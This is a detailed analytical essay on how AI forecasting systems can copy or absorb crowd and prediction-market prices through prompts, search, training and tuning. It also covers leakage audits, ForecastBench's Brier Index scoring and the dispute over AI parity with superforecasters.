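An altered-price experiment would have to vary the source of the number as well as its value. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a suitable design for general estimates, presenting the same number either as the output of a random generator or as a figure from a reliable source. A forecaster that updates soundly should follow the number when it is attributed to the reliable source and ignore it when it is described as random.

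Changing the source would still not distinguish a forecaster that updates soundly from one that only copies market prices. To tell them apart, the experimenter could add a report of an event that happened after the market price was recorded. The next table shows how four hypothetical forecasters would respond.

| Forecaster | Response to a number labelled as a market price | Response to a number labelled as random | Moves when new evidence appears |
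|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all such numbers | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Repeats any number | 1 | 1 | No |
| Repeats market prices only | 1 | 0 | No |
| Updates soundly, with little information of its own | Close to 1 | 0 | Yes |

The new evidence would have to be strong enough to justify a clear change. For the rate-cut question, it might be a report, published the day after the market price was recorded, that inflation had jumped. ForecastBench's runs with news come close to this, but nobody selected the articles for information that the price lacked. If the price already reflected the news, a model may have been right to ignore it and keep to the price.

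The experimenter would also have to judge the forecasts by how they responded to the false price rather than by their accuracy, since following that price would worsen the Brier score even if relying on it was reasonable. The model could not have web access during the test, because a search might turn up the real price and reveal that the one in the prompt was wrong.

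## How crowd forecasts reach a model that was not given them

A model may still have access to the market price when the prompt leaves it out. A system with web access may find the price online, and one without web access may have learned it in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this "piggybacking on human forecasts" and gives the example of a Manifold Markets question about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it, and explaining their bets, since May 2023. A model that matches the crowd on such a question may have taken its forecast from those bets and explanations.

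### Routes through search and training

The most direct way is through live search. A system forecasting a rate cut sends a query such as "chance of December rate cut", and the search engine returns a Polymarket or Kalshi page with the current price at the top. Once the text of that page is in the model's prompt, the model is in much the same position as the ForecastBench models that received a freeze value. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model could trivially earn a top score this way on ForecastBench questions that had not yet resolved, because the benchmark scored those against the crowd forecast.

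A forecaster that never opens a market's website can still find its prices in news articles. Reporters often quote betting odds on elections and central-bank meetings, such as an 80% chance of an interest-rate cut. The quoted price may be days old when the forecaster reads it, in which case a forecast that relies on it will match an earlier market price better than the current one.

In many systems, one model searches the web and another makes the forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a leading entry from the company Cassi generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, and passes them to an ensemble of models. A relevance filter would tend to keep a prediction market's page on the question being forecast, because the page is directly about that question.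 If a model then summarises "80% on Polymarket" as "observers consider a cut likely", the forecasting model receives the crowd's opinion without the number or the name of the market.

Edited pages cause trouble mainly in backtests, which ask a model to forecast past events using only information from before a chosen date. Search engines can restrict results by date, but a page that first appeared in 2017 may contain text from last week. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about the share price of the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The service returned a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a financial website, and mentioned analysts' forecasts in the same sentence. A live display of betting odds would likewise add a much later market price to an old article.

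Finally, a model can learn prices in training. Training data gathered from the web probably includes many market pages, which contain the question, the price history and the traders' comments. Even if the model retains only a rough association, such as that most people expected a cut, this would pull its forecast towards the crowd's.

Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on a developer's published "knowledge cutoff", the date at which a model's training data supposedly ends. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers' prompt gave the cutoff as November, it produced the correct date. The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided that the developer does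 not later add news to the model's system prompt.

### Leaking the odds without leaking the answer

Search results and training data can leak either the outcome of an event or the crowd's forecast of it. A model can get a perfect score by using a leaked outcome, or match the crowd's score by copying a leaked forecast. Researchers have measured leaked outcomes much more carefully than leaked crowd forecasts.

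*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, by El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), is the largest audit of date filters. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before each question opened. A language model graded the pages for information from after that date. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. These figures rise to 71% and 81% when pages with strong clues are included.

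Some of these pages had changed since publication, such as a missile database that listed new launches as they happened. Others were old articles with recent headlines in the sidebar, or pages with the wrong date. A page could also reveal the answer by what it omitted. One question from 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, and the search returned a timeline of their relations up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

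El Lahib and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 without search results, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer. Almost all of the benefit of searching therefore came from the leaks. These 93 questions were chosen because their answers had leaked, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

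A filter designed to catch such leaks can let crowd forecasts through. The table shows four hypothetical sentences that a search might return in a backtest of the rate-cut question.

| Text returned by the search | When someone wrote it | Filter for later facts | Filter for market odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank cut rates on Wednesday" | After the forecast date | Removes it | Keeps it |
| "Traders see an 80% chance of a cut" | Before the forecast date | Keeps it | Removes it |
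| "Traders see a 97% chance of a cut" | After the forecast date, on an older page | May keep it | Removes it |
| "Markets have all but priced in a cut" | Before the forecast date | Keeps it | May keep it |

The third sentence is especially damaging. Because it is a prediction, a filter for reported events might pass it, even though it contains most of the answer. If both prices are calibrated, copying the 97% has an expected Brier score of 0.03, against 0.16 for copying the 80% available on the forecast date. A forecaster that only copied the later price would therefore appear to have beaten the market by a wide margin.

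The audit in *OracleProto* (2026), a system for running backtests, counted a search result as a leak only if it stated a fact from after the cutoff, and explicitly allowed predictions. GPT 6.1 Sol checked 10,000 results that had passed the system's filter and marked 137 (1.37%) as leaks. Human reviewers agreed with all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 that the model had marked as clean. An 80% market price that passed the filter would not have counted towards the 1.37%. The filter is stricter than the audit and removes speculation about later events, so it may have caught some betting odds.

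Checking the model's reasoning instead of its search results does not keep crowd forecasts out. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) introduces TimeSPEC, a method that breaks a forecast's rationale into claims and admits only those it can verify as predating the forecast. This is a better safeguard than telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date, since models cannot reliably tell when they learned something. However, "Polymarket had the cut at 80% on Monday" is a true claim that predates the forecast, so a system could pass every check and still submit the market's 80%.

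Restricting the test to recent questions has a similar weakness. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) put 254 questions from Manifold Markets to 15 models without web access. On the original set, the large commercial models seemed 35.8% better than small ones that run on an ordinary computer. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, the gap shrank to 8.9%, which suggests that the larger models had remembered many of the earlier outcomes.

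The models could not have remembered the outcomes of those 94 questions, but they may have remembered market prices. A model with an August cutoff could have been trained on months of trading data for a question that opened in spring 2025 and resolved that autumn. Douven's results suggest that the models made little use of any such prices, because they were substantially less accurate than the market had been at each model's cutoff. A model that recalled and repeated those prices would have been about as accurate as the market was then.

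### What the AIA Forecaster's audit counted

Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of the AIA Forecaster's search results contained what they call foreknowledge. The system makes many searches for each question, so the share of questions with at least one leak could be much higher. If leaks were spread at random, a question with 20 search results would have a 28% chance of at least one leak. Leaks tend to cluster on particular questions, which would make the true share lower.

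To get the estimate, a language model examined 4,411 search results and flagged 236. People then checked a sample of 502 results. Only 16 of the 81 flagged results in the sample were real leaks, but the model had missed 9 leaks among the other 421. Alur and colleagues used these rates to estimate that the model had flagged about 47 leaks in the full set and missed 26.

The second of those numbers is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the checked sample but only 5% of the full set, so the sample underrepresented unflagged results and the missed leaks among them. If 9 in 421 unflagged results were leaks, the 4,175 unflagged results in the full set would contain about 89, not 26. That would bring the overall rate to about 3%, which is still low. The leaks also seem to have had little effect on the system's accuracy. Removing every flagged forecast changed its Brier score on ForecastBench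 only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, though this did not remove the leaks that the model had missed.

The leak rate also depends on which model does the searching. When Alur and colleagues ran their system with gpt-oss-120b on questions from liquid markets, 17% of its searches leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. Its Brier score of 0.1076 was better than the market's 0.1106, a result they dismissed as "a mirage". El Lahib and colleagues used the same model to measure the effect of leaks, so other models might have gained less from the same pages.

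None of these figures measures exposure to crowd forecasts. The checking model's task was to judge whether the forecaster had information about events after the cutoff, especially the outcome. A news story from before the cutoff that quoted a betting price would have counted as legitimate evidence. When Alur and colleagues wanted a forecast made without the market price, they separately blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. They did not report how often other pages quoted those prices.

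They also ran the system on questions that had not yet resolved, so the outcomes could not have leaked, though the market odds could have. On 1,750 open markets in August 2025, the mean squared difference between the system's forecasts and the market prices was 0.091 without search and 0.052 with it. Search may have moved the forecasts closer to the prices because the system read the same news as the traders, or because that news included the prices. But 0.052 corresponds to a typical gap of about 23 percentage points, so the system was not just copying the market.

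### The *Financial Times* test on interest rates

A *Financial Times* backtest published in July 2026 shows how a system can be kept from seeing the outcome but still be exposed to the market's forecasts. The newspaper compared an AI forecasting system with the market and with superforecasters on US Federal Reserve decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper used knowledge-cutoff controls to prevent leaks. The AI performed as well as the market, and the newspaper judged that "it at least does not perform worse".

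A system that copied the market would also draw level, and this system's rationales suggest that it relied heavily on market forecasts. Besides the April 2026 rationale, in which the system acknowledged relying heavily on market trackers, Good Judgment cites one from a week before the September 2025 meeting that listed Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool as the starting points for its "outside view". FedWatch converts the prices of interest-rate futures into probabilities for each Fed decision, so its output is already a crowd forecast. A control meant to keep the model from learning about later events would not need to block it.

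The system did not follow the market exactly, however. Before the September meeting, the market-implied chance of a cut was in the low 90s, while the AI's forecast dropped below 90% before converging with the market. The superforecasters stayed at 100%, and the Fed cut rates, so the AI had moved away from the market in the wrong direction. Good Judgment argues that a system anchored to market trackers cannot resist a market overreaction because "it will move when the market moves", but that is too strong, since this system did depart from the market. The newspaper concluded more narrowly that the system lacked "the judgment to see where the market errs".

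Forecasters seem able to do better than match the market on Fed decisions. Good Judgment's *'Superforecasters' tend to beat the market* quotes the *Financial Times* journalist Joel Suss, who found that superforecasters had beaten the futures market on these decisions in 2023, in 2024 and in 2025 up to the time he wrote.

The backtest is still fairly weak evidence about copying. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so there were only about 14 decisions to forecast, and the market was confident about many of them. The two rationales come from a company that competes with AI forecasters and had reason to choose the most telling examples. A system may also cite a market tracker that barely influenced its forecast, or rely on one without mentioning it. The test would have been more informative if the newspaper had also run the system without access to FedWatch and the prediction markets.

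### Tuning a model towards the crowd

Developers can also build the crowd's opinion into a forecaster by using crowd forecasts as targets. They do this because outcomes are noisy and may take months to arrive. A sound forecast of 80% looks bad one time in five. A crowd forecast is less noisy and available immediately, so a developer can test many versions of a system in an afternoon.

As with ForecastBench's unresolved questions, a version of the system that improved on the crowd would score worse than one that copied it.

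In this way, the model can pick up the crowd's habits, such as how confident to be about elections or how much weight to give a news report, without seeing any crowd price for a new question. These habits can help a weak forecaster a good deal, but they become less useful as the forecaster approaches the crowd's accuracy.

Metaculus' *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (June 2025) describes a program that generated different instructions for a model and scored the resulting forecasts against the community prediction, the platform's aggregate of its users' forecasts. The best prompts improved GPT-4.1-nano's forecasts significantly and GPT-4.1's moderately, but did not improve DeepSeek-R1's. These prompts seemed to carry over to other models from the same company but not to models from other companies.

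Metaculus then used the tuned GPT-4.1 prompt in its live tournament in autumn 2025, which scored forecasts against actual outcomes. Over about 350 questions, the tuned prompt averaged +2.76 points per question and the original +4.71 (higher is better), so the tuning that had brought GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the crowd's had apparently made them worse.

Metaculus offered several explanations but did not test them:

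- The community predictions may have been out of date, so the program rewarded prompts for matching old opinions.
- Matching an opinion may be a different skill from predicting an outcome.
- The questions used for tuning may not have resembled those in the tournament.
- The program ran each prompt once per question, whereas, as Wilson, who ran the experiment, explains, Metaculus' bots usually combine five runs. A prompt that works best for a single forecast may not work best for an average.

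Chance is another possibility. The difference between the two prompts is smaller than the margins of error for similar Metaculus bots, which have been roughly three or four points on about 300 questions. The comparison is somewhat more precise than those margins suggest, because both prompts were tested on nearly the same questions. The program had also picked the winner from many candidates, and the candidate that does best on one set of questions will usually do less well on the next.

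Surveys of people who build forecasting bots are inconclusive. Among the prize winners in autumn 2025, those who tested their bots against the community prediction tended to score slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.32 (p = 0.08). *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey from spring 2026, found the opposite tendency, with a correlation of +0.17 (p = 0.32). Neither correlation is statistically significant.

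### Blocking, freezing, redacting and logging

The most direct control is to hide the crowd forecast. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that in early 2025 Metaculus asked professional forecasters to answer some of the same questions as its bots, and kept the professionals' tournament private so that the bots could not copy their forecasts. This works well for a crowd the organiser controls, but the organiser cannot hide a Polymarket contract on the same event or stop a newspaper from quoting it.

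Blocking prediction market websites keeps a model from reading crowd forecasts there directly, but a list of the largest markets will miss smaller ones, bookmakers, and tools such as FedWatch that draw on ordinary financial markets. Forecasts can also reach the model through news articles, or through a search service that reads a blocked page itself and returns only a summary. Evaluators who use such a service need to apply the block to the pages it reads as well as the links it returns.

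A frozen document set, saved before the forecast date, prevents later edits, including later prices, from reaching the model. El Lahib and colleagues recommend this approach but did not test it. The saved pages still contain any odds they showed at the time, so the model can see prices that were current on the forecast date.

A modern search engine's ranking can reveal later events even when the pages it ranks are frozen. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology appeared prominently, though few people outside the field had heard of it then. They suggest using simple word-matching or older search models, which contain no information about later events but may find less useful material. In some backtests, the choice of questions also reveals answers. If a data set contains only questions that have already resolved,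 and one of them asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be yes, because the question could not resolve to no until 2036.

Redaction removes the odds from documents and leaves the rest. A program can easily delete "80% on Polymarket", but the crowd's opinion also appears in bookmakers' fractional odds, futures prices and phrases such as "widely expected". Deleting all of these would remove legitimate evidence, because an economist's reasons for expecting a rate cut often come in the same sentence as the expectation. Removing stories that quoted a badly wrong market price could also make a system look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues note that discarding articles with later information can have this effect, because those articles may also contain earlier reports that would have misled the forecaster.

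Logs of everything the model retrieved let an evaluator look for leaks, though they do not prevent them. The evaluator can search the logs for market names and percentages, record the date of each price, and report how many questions were affected instead of how many pages. An overall rate is not enough, and *OracleProto* recommends examining individual cases too. Logs do not cover what a model remembers from training or learned from tuning. They can show that the model retrieved a price, but not whether the price affected its forecast. To test that, the evaluator has to run the model again on the same documents with the price deleted.

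Paleka and colleagues propose that ambitious benchmarks stop hiding the crowd forecast and instead measure how much each system improves on it. Evaluators could then give every system past market prices and would no longer need to screen search results for odds, though they would still have to keep out later prices and leaked outcomes. Such a benchmark would not show how well a system forecasts when there is no market price to start from.

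## ForecastBench and the score of a pure copier

ForecastBench already does much of what Paleka and colleagues propose. On half of its questions, it gives forecasters a market price and scores them by how much they improve on the market. It also publishes the forecasts, so outsiders can check what the top scores mean. This makes it the best-documented case of price-copying by AI forecasters.

### Question types and leaderboards

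The Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, temperatures and sports statistics. One from September 2025 asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley a month later. The other half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

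Only the market questions come with a probability that forecasters can copy. For a dataset question, forecasters see the latest value of the series, but they can't tell from a $40 share price alone how likely the price is to be higher in a month.

Bastani and colleagues describe two main leaderboards. The Baseline board ranks models that the institute runs itself, without tools or market prices. The Tournament board is open to outside teams, allows any tools and methods, and supplies the freeze value with each market question. Entries appear 50 days after their first forecasts, once enough questions have resolved for a fairly stable ranking. A preliminary board ranks newer entries, but only on dataset questions.

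The overall Tournament score gives the two question types equal weight. In August 2026 the superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each dataset question.

### The difficulty adjustment and the Brier Index

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and systems that entered in 2026 answered entirely different questions. To compare the two, the institute subtracts a measure of difficulty from the Brier score on each question. For market questions on the Tournament board, that measure is the Brier score of the due-date price, the market price on the day forecasts are due:

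Adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − due-date price's Brier score

The adjusted score is the edge with its sign reversed. On the 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the due-date price had 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173 and their edge was +0.0173.

The institute tested the adjustment in simulations where it knew how good each forecaster was. According to Dominus, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. The Baseline board now estimates difficulty from the models' own scores instead, because the institute considers the due-date price an unfair reference for models without tools.

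Adjusted scores can be negative, which makes them awkward to read. The institute therefore adds a constant, *C*, equal to the average Brier score of the due-date price over all resolved market questions. Since March 2026 it has converted the result to a scale on which higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, a perfect forecaster gets 100 and a constant 50% forecast gets 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, explain that a forecaster would get an index of 70.6 by giving 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that does not. The index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. A forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to the rest would be on the right side of 50% every time but would have an index of only 51.

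Kučinskas and colleagues described the index as strictly proper, then withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026 after readers pointed out the mistake. On a single question, taking the square root leaves the absolute error, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating their probabilities. The incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears by ten independent questions, and the leaderboard uses hundreds. The institute also averages the scores before taking the square root, so the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the adjusted Brier score.

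### GPT-4.5 and the supplied prices

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any AI model on the Tournament board's market questions. This was odd because OpenAI had released it in February and several newer models had joined the board since. Bastani and colleagues found that it was copying the prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The median difference was half a percentage point.

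The median is more informative than the correlation because it shows that at least half of GPT-4.5's forecasts were within about half a point of the price. If the prices had a standard deviation of 35 points, forecasts could scatter around a straight line by nearly 4 points and still have a correlation of 0.994.

The exact matches are harder to interpret because many ForecastBench prices are close to 0% or 100%, and two forecasters who both think an event is almost impossible may independently say 1%. Matching a price of 37% would be better evidence of copying, but Bastani and colleagues do not say how many of the 26 matches were at prices like this.

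The conditions of the test make copying the most likely explanation. The institute itself ran GPT-4.5, with the price in the prompt and without news or web search, so the model had little other information. In the paired runs, models under these conditions did much worse without the price. GPT-4.5 may have treated the price as the best forecast available, which would have been correct given how little else it had.

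The supplied prices were about ten days old, and Bastani and colleagues note that a model could improve its score by looking up the current ones.

Copying also hides progress. The best AI scores on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year on the Tournament board and by 0.036 on the Baseline board, where models receive no prices. Two models that copy the same price get the same score, even if the newer one is far more capable. A more capable model can improve its Tournament score only by using the price better or by using information the price does not reflect.

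Bastani and colleagues say that the Baseline board "tells the real story" on market questions. It is the better measure of how quickly unaided models are improving, but much of that improvement may come from learning what traders already knew. A model that started with a Brier score of 0.24 and improved by 0.036 a year would reach about 0.13 after three years, still much worse than a market price that scores 0.08.

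### The parity dispute

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The top system was from the company Cassi, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, which no AI model had done before that summer. The institute considered this significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events.

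The announcement is based on tests of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and DeepMind entries, so the institute could not reject equal accuracy for any of them. But a test with few questions often fails to distinguish forecasters who differ in accuracy. On market questions in August, Cassi's edge was 0.0047 larger than the superforecasters'. The confidence intervals that Dominus reports for the two edges imply a margin of error of about 0.024 on that difference, so Cassi could have been clearly better or clearly worse.

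The institute acknowledged most of this, noting that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 was becoming less reliable.

Good Judgment replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It mainly objected that the institute had compared AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and with little chance to update, whereas Good Judgment's own forecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. In an earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company estimated that each question had received about eight human forecasts, while its own most basic service uses at least 16 people per question.

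These are good reasons not to treat the 2024 median as the best that superforecasters can do. It is less clear whether the age of the forecasts favours the AI systems. The adjustment measures the superforecasters against the market prices of 2024 and Cassi against those of 2026. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, the same edge over them is harder to achieve now and the comparison is unfair to Cassi, whereas if they have become less accurate, it is unfair to the superforecasters.

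Good Judgment also argued that some market questions require little judgement. Its examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Data on past goals and temperatures would help a lot in answering both.

The number of AI entries is also a problem because, as a survey participant quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* put it, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." In that survey, which the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, though some who expected an early win doubted it would mean much.

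Not every experienced forecaster shared Good Judgment's scepticism. In August, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents were now close to human performance, reversing the view he or she had held a year before. De Neufville had been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and so had an interest opposed to Good Judgment's.

Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention copying. In April the company had written that it would be surprising if other entrants were not fetching live prices when they submitted forecasts. It gave no evidence about any particular system, but the suspicion was reasonable, because the rules allowed entrants to use live prices and doing so would have improved most entries' scores.

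### What a copier would score

Dominus added a missing figure to this dispute by working out what a copier would score on the market questions. The scoring rule already determines the answer. A forecaster who submits the due-date price has an adjusted score of zero, so after the institute adds *C*, the copier's Brier score is simply *C*. On 11 August 2026 *C* was 0.076935:

(1 − √0.076935) × 100 = 72.26

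A forecaster who can see only the freeze value does slightly worse, because that price is older. Dominus found 3,175 resolved questions for which both prices were available. The freeze value had a Brier score of 0.084268 and the due-date price 0.076674, a difference of 0.007594. Adding this to *C* gives 0.084529:

(1 − √0.084529) × 100 = 70.93

The same calculation reproduces the published scores of Cassi and the superforecasters.

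| Forecaster | Adjusted score | After adding *C* | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier of the freeze value | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.9 |
| Copier of the due-date price | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Cassi, May 2026 entry | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the copier of the freeze value, and 239 scored no better than the copier of the due-date price. These counts are not adjusted for chance, so some of the 34 entries that beat the due-date copier may have done so by luck. The comparison also depends on the copier answering a representative sample of the questions.

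Dominus treats 70.93 as the score for adding nothing, because no forecaster's prompt included the due-date price. That is the right reference for a model without web access. A system with web access could fetch a live price shortly before the deadline and score close to 72.26, so 72.26 is the safer reference for most outside entries.

In April 2026, Good Judgment stressed that superforecasters led the nearest AI entry on the leaderboard's market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Copying the due-date price would have scored 76.3, so the best AI entry was slightly less accurate than the market. It probably beat the freeze value, which would have scored about 74.8 if the gap between the two prices' scores was the same as in August.

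Dominus recommends drawing the copier's score as a horizontal line on the leaderboard. Without that line, people tend to compare a score with 50. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes 50% on the index as an uninformed guess, and its chart shows the overall score by default. A model that scores 70 on market questions looks far better than a guess, although it could have scored slightly higher by repeating the number in its prompt.

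### Tests against the market price

A score above the copier's may be due to luck, so Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times for each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. The 95% interval for the average edge over the copier lay entirely below zero for 437 entries and entirely above zero for two.

| Entry | Edge over due-date price | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
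| Cassi, May 2026 entry | +0.0220 | +0.0055 to +0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | +0.0173 | +0.0016 to +0.0354 | 0.017 |

Two successes in 527 tests are weak evidence of an edge. A forecaster with no true edge has a 2.5% chance of an interval entirely above zero. Excluding the 437 entries that clearly did worse than the price leaves 90, and if none of them had an edge, about two would still pass by luck.

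Dominus corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/527, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Cassi's 0.004 was far above the first threshold of about 0.0001, and the superforecasters' 0.017 was far above the second. Neither would have passed even if the calculation had included only the 90 remaining entries.

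The correction raised the number of entries significantly worse than the price from 437 to 442, because its p-value cutoff rises with the number of discoveries. With 442 discoveries the cutoff is about 0.042, whereas a 95% interval excludes zero only if the one-sided p-value is below 0.025.

Dominus argues that Cassi's and the superforecasters' p-values deserve attention even without the correction, because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but much less so for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it ranked highest, and the August test used many of the same resolved questions, so the system would tend to look good again.

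The tests also compare each entry with the due-date price, which is a harder benchmark than the price forecasters were shown (the freeze value), the one Dominus's summary refers to. A model that copied the freeze value exactly would have an edge of about −0.0076 and could be among the 442, so fewer than 442 entries probably did significantly worse than the freeze value. Cassi and the superforecasters probably have larger edges over the freeze value, and these might be more significant, but Dominus did not test them.

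The questions the superforecasters answered all came from one round, so the mix of questions could also have distorted the superforecasters' edge. Forecasters generally do better against the market when its price is near 50%, so Dominus checked whether that round included too many such questions. Correcting for the mix raised the edge only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

A comparison on shared questions avoids this problem. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) examined 200 market questions from two rounds in autumn 2025. All five systems in the table had the market price as an input. The last column gives the difference from the price on the questions each system answered.

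| System | Market questions available | Brier Index minus the price's |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin Murphy's system | 200 | +3.7 |
| Cassi (earlier entry) | 200 | +0.6 |
| Foresight-32B | 100 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 200 | −1.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100 | −4.9 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Cassi's earlier entry was therefore about as accurate as the market, which fits its leaderboard score in April.

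Kevin Murphy's system apparently added something to the price. Its index was 77.1 without the price and between 84 and 85 with it, depending on the version, while copying the price alone would have scored 81.5. The informed forecaster in the two-signal example shows the same pattern.

However, the other systems made their forecasts live, while Murphy ran this one later, on questions that had already resolved. An audit of one round found that 21 of the 1,375 search results the system used contained later information. That is 1.5%, but if each leak concerned a different question, they would have affected about a tenth of the round's 200 questions. When Murphy deliberately let the system see later information, its index on market questions rose by 14 points, so even a few leaks could account for part of a 3.7-point lead. The system could also look up Polymarket and Manifold prices up to the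 forecast date, and those prices may have been newer than the one it had to beat.

### Resemblance and Cassi's crowd adjustment

Many entries on the Tournament board have forecasts that resemble market prices. Dominus examined 531 sets of forecasts and found that 77 had a correlation with the market price above 0.95, including nine above 0.99. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, "red-lizard", was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its questions.

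These figures are weaker evidence of copying than the similar ones for GPT-4.5, because outside teams do not publish their prompts. On the many questions priced close to 0% or 100%, a forecaster who reads the news carefully will often be within half a point of the market without looking at the price. A forecaster who did use a price may have used the freeze value or a live one.

Questions on which the price moved a lot in the last ten days would narrow down where the forecasts came from. If the price rose from 60% to 80%, a forecast of 60% would suggest that the forecaster copied the freeze value. A forecast of 80% would rule out simple copying of the freeze value, but it could come from either a live price or the news.

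The superforecasters also had the prices for all 90 market questions in the human survey, and one described moving their forecast towards that of a more confident crowd. If using the price disqualifies an AI forecaster, it should disqualify the superforecasters too. It is fairer to measure both against the price, and in August both had a positive edge.

Cassi is one of the few outside teams to have described how its system uses prices. Its earlier entry was called "ensemble_2_crowdadj", where "crowdadj" stands for crowd adjustment. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) explains that on market questions the system takes an extra step and compares its own forecast with the market price. If the two differ significantly, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it.

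The system makes its own forecast before it consults the market, so this is not copying. But the price improves the result. The adjusted version beat Cassi's unadjusted entry, "ensemble_2", by nearly 0.01 Brier points. If that figure refers to the overall score, the gain on market questions was about twice as large, since the adjustment doesn't affect dataset questions. The comparison may understate how much Cassi relies on the crowd, because the unadjusted version also searched the web and could have found market prices there.

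The review step could have improved the forecasts by correcting mistakes or by moving them closer to the market price whenever the two disagreed. One could test this by comparing the review step with a fixed rule, such as always moving the forecast halfway to the price. If the language model did no better than the rule, its review would have added nothing beyond the crowd's forecast.

It is also unclear how the May 2026 entry used prices. The institute wrote in July that the system's overall architecture had stayed similar and that it now gathered and organised information better, but did not mention the crowd adjustment.

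### Why scores from different dates do not match

Good Judgment's figure of 80.3 for the superforecasters on market questions was correct in April 2026. By August the leaderboard listed them at 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score had stayed at about −0.0173.

The index fell because *C* rose. The average Brier score of the due-date price changes as more questions resolve, and the questions that resolved between April and August were harder for the market. Dominus calculated that *C* increased by 36.9%, which lowered the index of every forecaster whose adjusted score did not change.

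| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Copier of the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Difference | 4.0 | 3.3 |

The superforecasters' lead over the copier also shrank, from 4.0 points to 3.3, because the square root turns the same difference in Brier score into fewer index points when the scores are higher. Comparing an AI system's August index with the superforecasters' April index would therefore be a mistake.

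The ratio between two Brier scores also changes with *C*. Good Judgment converted the April index values back to Brier scores of 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With the same adjusted scores and the August value of *C*, the Brier scores would be 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error would be only 33% larger. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score because the difference of about 0.02 stays the same.

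Cassi's system moved into first place on 29 June 2026, when it first passed the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions. The drift did not cause this change, since adding the same constant to every adjusted score cannot change their order.

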